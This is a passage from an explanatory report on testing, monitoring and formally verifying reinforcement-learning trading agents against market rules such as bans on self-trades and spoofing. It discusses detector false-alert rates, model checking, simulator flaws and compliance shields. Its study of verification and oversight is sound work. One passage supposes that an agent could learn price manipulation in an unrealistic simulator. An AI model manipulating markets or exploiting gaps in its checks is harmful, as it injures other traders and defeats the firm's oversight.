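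A limit can instead apply to the whole period at once. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a constraint of this form:

P(no violation in the whole period) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.01, agent B passes and agent A fails. Limiting the average to 0.01 violations a year also guarantees at least a 99% chance of a clean year, because the chance of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number. But that limit would also reject agent B, so the two kinds of limit are not equivalent. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives theoretical bounds indicating that an agent trained directly on the probability can balance safety and performance better.

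The strictest limit must hold on every path, which means every course that events could take. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as:

P(total cost ≤ ξ) = 1

Here ξ is the total cost allowed in a single run, and a ban sets it to zero.

| Limit | Agent A | Agent B | Agent that cannot break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2.5 expected violations a year | Passes | Passes | Passes |
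| At least a 99% chance of a clean year | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| No violation on any path | Fails | Fails | Passes |

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a small example to compare a limit on average damage with a limit that every run must meet. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right and stop causing damage. If damage must never exceed five units, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the average damage must stay within five units, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. This policy causes no damage in 17% of runs and more than ten units in 13%.

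Even a 99% chance of a clean year is a demanding target, because it allows an agent to break the rule on only about one trading day in 25,000, if days are independent. If a firm runs 100 independent agents that each meet this target, the chance that all of them have a clean year is only 37%.

### What a clean test can prove

Borjigin and He reported no violations in 100 simulated days. If an agent breaks a rule on a fraction p of days, and the days are independent, its chance of 100 clean days is (1 − p)^100. This chance is 5% when p is 2.95%, so the test rules out only violation rates above 2.95%, or about seven days a year, with 95% confidence.

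After n clean days, the highest rate still possible is roughly 3/n, so small rates take a long time to rule out.

| Highest rate the test should allow | Clean days needed |
|---|---|
| 2.95% of days, about seven a year | 100 |
| 0.4% of days, one a year | About 750 |
| 0.004% of days, for a 99% chance of a clean year | About 75,000 |

On a real exchange, 75,000 trading days would take 300 years. A simulator could produce them quickly, but simulated days are often not independent. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) started 1,024 simulated buying runs and 1,024 selling runs from 20 real trading days. They treat each day, rather than each run, as independent because runs from the same day share its conditions. When they used fewer than five days, the estimated error ranges were often too narrow, containing the full-sample result only 40–68% of the time.

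The same problem would affect a compliance test. A thousand independent runs without a violation would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the violation rate. If the runs all came from the same 20 days, and the agent's behaviour depended mostly on the day, the effective sample size would be closer to 20 and the upper bound closer to 14%.

Repeated testing also weakens the evidence. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an agent, each of which breaks the rule on 2.95% of days. Each version has a 5% chance of passing the 100-day test, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A firm should therefore set aside some test days that the developer has never used, and record how many versions it has tried on them.

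A tester can also search deliberately for situations that make the agent fail, such as a price jump that leads a market maker to trade against its own old quotes. This usually finds faults faster than random testing. But as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a search that finds no failure does not guarantee that none exists.

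### When most alerts are false

A firm can also monitor an agent's live orders with a detector, but if misconduct is rare, most of the alerts may be false. In simulated tests, Byrd's spoofing detector wrongly flagged about 7 in every 100,000 honest sequences of messages and caught almost all the spoofing. The share of its alerts that are correct, called its precision, also depends on how common spoofing is:

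precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of sequences that are spoofing, t is the share of spoofing sequences that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest sequences that it flags. The table shows the results for 10 million sequences at Byrd's error rate, if the detector catches all the spoofing.

| How common spoofing is | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
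| 3.2%, as in Byrd's data | 320,000 | About 680 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | About 700 | 93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | About 700 | About 12% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, a compliance team that spent ten minutes on each false alert would need about 117 hours to clear them all. Nobody knows the true rate of spoofing, but in most markets it is probably far below 3.2%.

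To reach 90% precision when 1 sequence in 100,000 is spoofing, the detector could flag at most about one honest sequence in 900,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 2.7 million honest sequences without a false alert, more than Byrd's whole dataset.

A second detector that dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept all the correct ones would leave only seven false alerts and raise precision to 93%. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but both might flag the same honest trader, such as the market maker behind all the false alerts from Nandi and colleagues' statistical detector.

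False alerts matter less if a firm uses the detector only to block its own agent's orders. At Byrd's error rate, the detector would block fewer than one message a day from an agent that sends 10,000 legitimate ones. A missed order also does much less harm than a mistaken accusation of spoofing.

### Checking every possibility in a model

Tests and detectors check particular sequences of events. A model checker is a program that considers every sequence a model allows and calculates the probability that a policy obeys a rule.

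The rule must first be stated precisely. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. It can express, for example, the rule that once an agent asks to cancel a sell offer, it must not send a buy order that could match that offer until the exchange confirms the cancellation.

Software then converts the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whether the agent has obeyed the rule. It has three states: clear, waiting and broken. A cancellation request moves the automaton from clear to waiting, and a confirmation moves it back. If the agent sends a matching buy order before the confirmation, the automaton moves to broken and stays there.

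The next step is to combine the automaton with a model of the market. Each state of the combined model contains a market state and an automaton state, as Hau and Abate (2026) explain in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. This gives the policy the memory it needs to follow a rule about past events, as the day counters did for wash sales. A market model with 14,551 states and this automaton would have up to 43,653 combined states.

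Suppose that in each second of waiting, the policy has a 1% chance of sending a forbidden buy order. If it doesn't, the exchange has a 90% chance of confirming the cancellation. The probability v of a violation before confirmation is then:

v = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × v

The last term covers the case where the agent is still waiting a second later and faces the same risk. Solving the equation gives v ≈ 1.1%. A model checker solves a similar set of equations for thousands of states at once, without simulating anything.

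In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) used the model checker Storm on neural networks that control agents in small simulated tasks. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on low fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but had zero probability of meeting this requirement, which can happen if the agent always reaches a state where it makes a mistake.

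Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, so it also matters whether the program checks every action the agent might choose or only the most likely one in each state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, checked such an agent both ways in a climbing game. The probability of a collision was 0 when they checked only the most likely actions and 1 when they included every action the agent might choose.

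### Too many states to check

Gross's models include a toy stock market in which a trader buys as much as possible, sells everything or holds, and prices move by at most one unit per step. The market model has 14,551 states, and the largest model in the study has 16,496. Gross and Spieker checked 40,960 states of the climbing game in about 22 minutes.

A real order book is far larger. Ten price levels on each side, with a price and a quantity for each, give 40 numbers. If a developer divides the range of each number into ten bins, there are 10^40 possible states. A program that checked a billion states per second would need about 3 × 10^23 years to check them all. Many of these states are impossible because prices must be in order, but even if only one in a trillion could occur, 10^28 would remain.

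This count leaves out the agent's own orders and everything the rule requires it to remember. A 30-day waiting period needs a separate automaton state for each day, so ten assets with separate waiting periods multiply the number of states by more than 30^10, or about 600 trillion. *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (2026) creates combined states only as training reaches them, instead of building such a model in full. This saves memory, but the program does not check situations that never arise during training.

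The alternative is a simpler market model. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) found that most detailed states of the order book are too rare for anyone to estimate what usually follows them. In their simulator, the probability of each event depends only on the spread and on which of 21 bins contains the imbalance between the quantities at the best bid and ask.

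A model with so few categories is much easier to check, but it treats very different market states as the same. An order book with one lot on each side and one with 50 lots on each side both count as balanced, although a single cancellation could empty one side of the first. A proof about the simplified model applies to the real market only if the differences the model leaves out don't affect whether the agent follows the rule.

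### When nobody knows the probabilities

Even a small model can give the wrong answer if its probabilities are wrong. In the cancellation example, if a busy exchange has a 50% chance of confirming a cancellation each second instead of 90%, the probability of a violation under the same policy rises from 1.1% to 2.0%. The 1.1% was calculated correctly, but from a model that assumed 90%.

Small errors in probabilities can also add up. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a children's board game that players can win with a probability of 63%. When the chance of each dice result could differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36, the best achievable probability ranged from 43% to 80%. Giving ranges like these is more honest than giving single numbers, but the ranges have to include the true values.

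Learning methods can work without a known model, though their guarantees are weaker. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) describes a method that rewards an agent for progress through the rule's automaton. If the number of states is finite, the method converges on a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the rule, and calculates that probability. The paper gives no general guarantee for continuous states, such as positions in space. Dividing continuous values into bins restores a finite model, but wide bins make it inaccurate and narrow ones make it huge.

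Even the best policy's chance of reaching its goal may also be well below 100%. In one of Gross's tasks, an agent crosses slippery ice, and the best policy succeeds only 82% of the time. A certificate that a policy is optimal therefore does not prove that it complies.

Hau and Abate's method keeps a range of beliefs about the unknown probabilities and updates them as the agent gains experience. Calculating the best action from those beliefs is often too slow, so the method samples possible futures and chooses the action that does best in the sample.

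*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the probabilities are completely unknown, no amount of data fixed in advance can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for temporal-logic goals. This is because a rare event may not have happened yet. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on each attempt, it takes about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

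Such a guarantee is possible if the developer knows the smallest probability in the model. Palasamudram and colleagues' method starts with a guess at this number, halves the guess at each stage and eventually learns an optimal policy. For a minimum probability of one in a million, the guess is small enough by stage 20. But a developer who doesn't know the true minimum can't tell when the guess is small enough, and nobody knows the smallest relevant probability in a stock market.

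Hidden information, such as other traders' plans, is another obstacle. Volk and colleagues note that verifying policies with hidden states is undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case. Programs can still calculate upper and lower bounds for some models.

A violation probability of exactly zero is much less sensitive to modeling errors. If the policy in the cancellation example never sends a matching buy order while it waits, v is zero whether the exchange confirms quickly or slowly. The model must include every event that can happen, but not how likely each one is.

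### Simulators that ignore the agent or overreact to it

Most of these methods rely on a simulated market, and the simplest kind replays historical data. Like Mizuta's backtest, a replay does not respond to the agent's orders. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) trains agents on a replay and acknowledges this limitation. If an agent does not spoof in a replay, that is therefore no evidence that it would not learn to spoof on a live exchange.

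Some newer simulators react to an agent's trades. In *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, Zhang and Yu trained ten programs to imitate trading in different historical periods, and a neural network combines their actions into a price change. In later tests on real price data, an agent trained in this market had an average maximum loss of 5.0%, compared with 9.1% for one trained on static data. However, the simulator has no order book, so it cannot test rules about self-trades, cancellations or sham orders.

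Other simulators generate order book messages one at a time, much as a language model generates text. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested five of these on five Nasdaq stocks by adding a large order split into 100 small pieces. They also ran each test with the added orders left out of the model's input. In all 25 combinations of simulator and stock, the price moved at least three times as far when the input included the orders, so the simulated traders did react to them.

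But the simulators didn't react realistically. In real markets, price impact typically grows with the square root of order size, which is an exponent of 0.5. The simulators' exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21. For the chipmaker AMD, they ranged from 0.66 to 0.93, so an order ten times as large moved the price 4.6 to 8.5 times as far, instead of about 3.2 times. The overall strength of the effect was also 4 to 17 times too large for AMD.

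In real markets, the price change caused by a large order usually shrinks to about two-thirds of its peak after the order finishes, and later to about half. None of the simulators showed a credible recovery, and for AMD, four of the five simulated prices kept moving in the direction of the order. Because the price change lasts, an agent could learn manipulation in these simulators that would fail on a real exchange. The simulators with the most realistic-looking messages did not reliably have the most realistic price effects, so a developer has to test these effects separately.

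In Noble and colleagues' simulator, a run of purchases makes sales more likely, so the price rises more and more slowly and then partly falls back. In one test of a trading strategy, profit kept growing with position size when the simulator ignored the strategy's own impact on the price, but levelled off or fell when that impact was included.

They fitted this feedback to a theoretical curve because most data on real large orders are private. The results of a price manipulation experiment in their simulator would therefore depend partly on the curve they chose. Their basic model, which lacks the feedback, also produces too few extreme price changes and no variation in market conditions from day to day. A compliance test in that model would leave out many of the days when an agent is most likely to fail.

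### Rules that need no forecast

These problems don't affect a check on the agent's own live orders in the same way. For example, the shield needs only two numbers to rule out a self-trade, the agent's highest buying price and the firm's lowest offer, rather than the 40 that describe the book. The result holds on every path, whatever other traders do.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes checks of this kind for limits on order size and capital. Each order needs a formal proof that it is within the limits, and the proof doesn't rely on estimates of intent or probability. The paper contrasts this with a filter that stops 99.9% of forbidden orders. If an agent attempts 1,000 forbidden orders, the filter has a 63% chance of letting at least one through.

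The paper overstates its result in concluding that erroneous orders "cannot physically reach the market". The proof covers only orders that pass through the check, and only errors that the limits describe. The proof also depends on accurate records, although a firm can compare its records with the exchange's.

A shield can correctly apply a rule about price effects and still block or allow the wrong orders, because the rule depends on a forecast that may be badly wrong. Suppose a firm forbids any order that would move the price by more than 10 basis points and estimates the effect with one of the simulators that Nigmatulin and colleagues tested on AMD. If the simulator overestimates the effect by a factor of 4 to 17, the shield will block orders that would actually move the price by 0.6 to 2.5 basis points. If the firm uses a historical replay instead, the estimated effect on later prices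 is always zero, so the shield will allow every order.

The firm could replace this rule with a fixed limit on how many shares the agent may trade per minute. A shield can guarantee that the agent stays within that limit, but not that the price will move by less than 10 basis points, because trading the same number of shares moves the price more when few others are trading.

Rules about an order's purpose have the same weakness. García Arenas's test for spoofing depends on what the algorithm would earn if a large order filled and what it would earn if the order did not fill. To apply the test, a firm needs a model of how other traders would respond. If the model overstates how easily the stock can be resold, a sham bid can pass as genuine.
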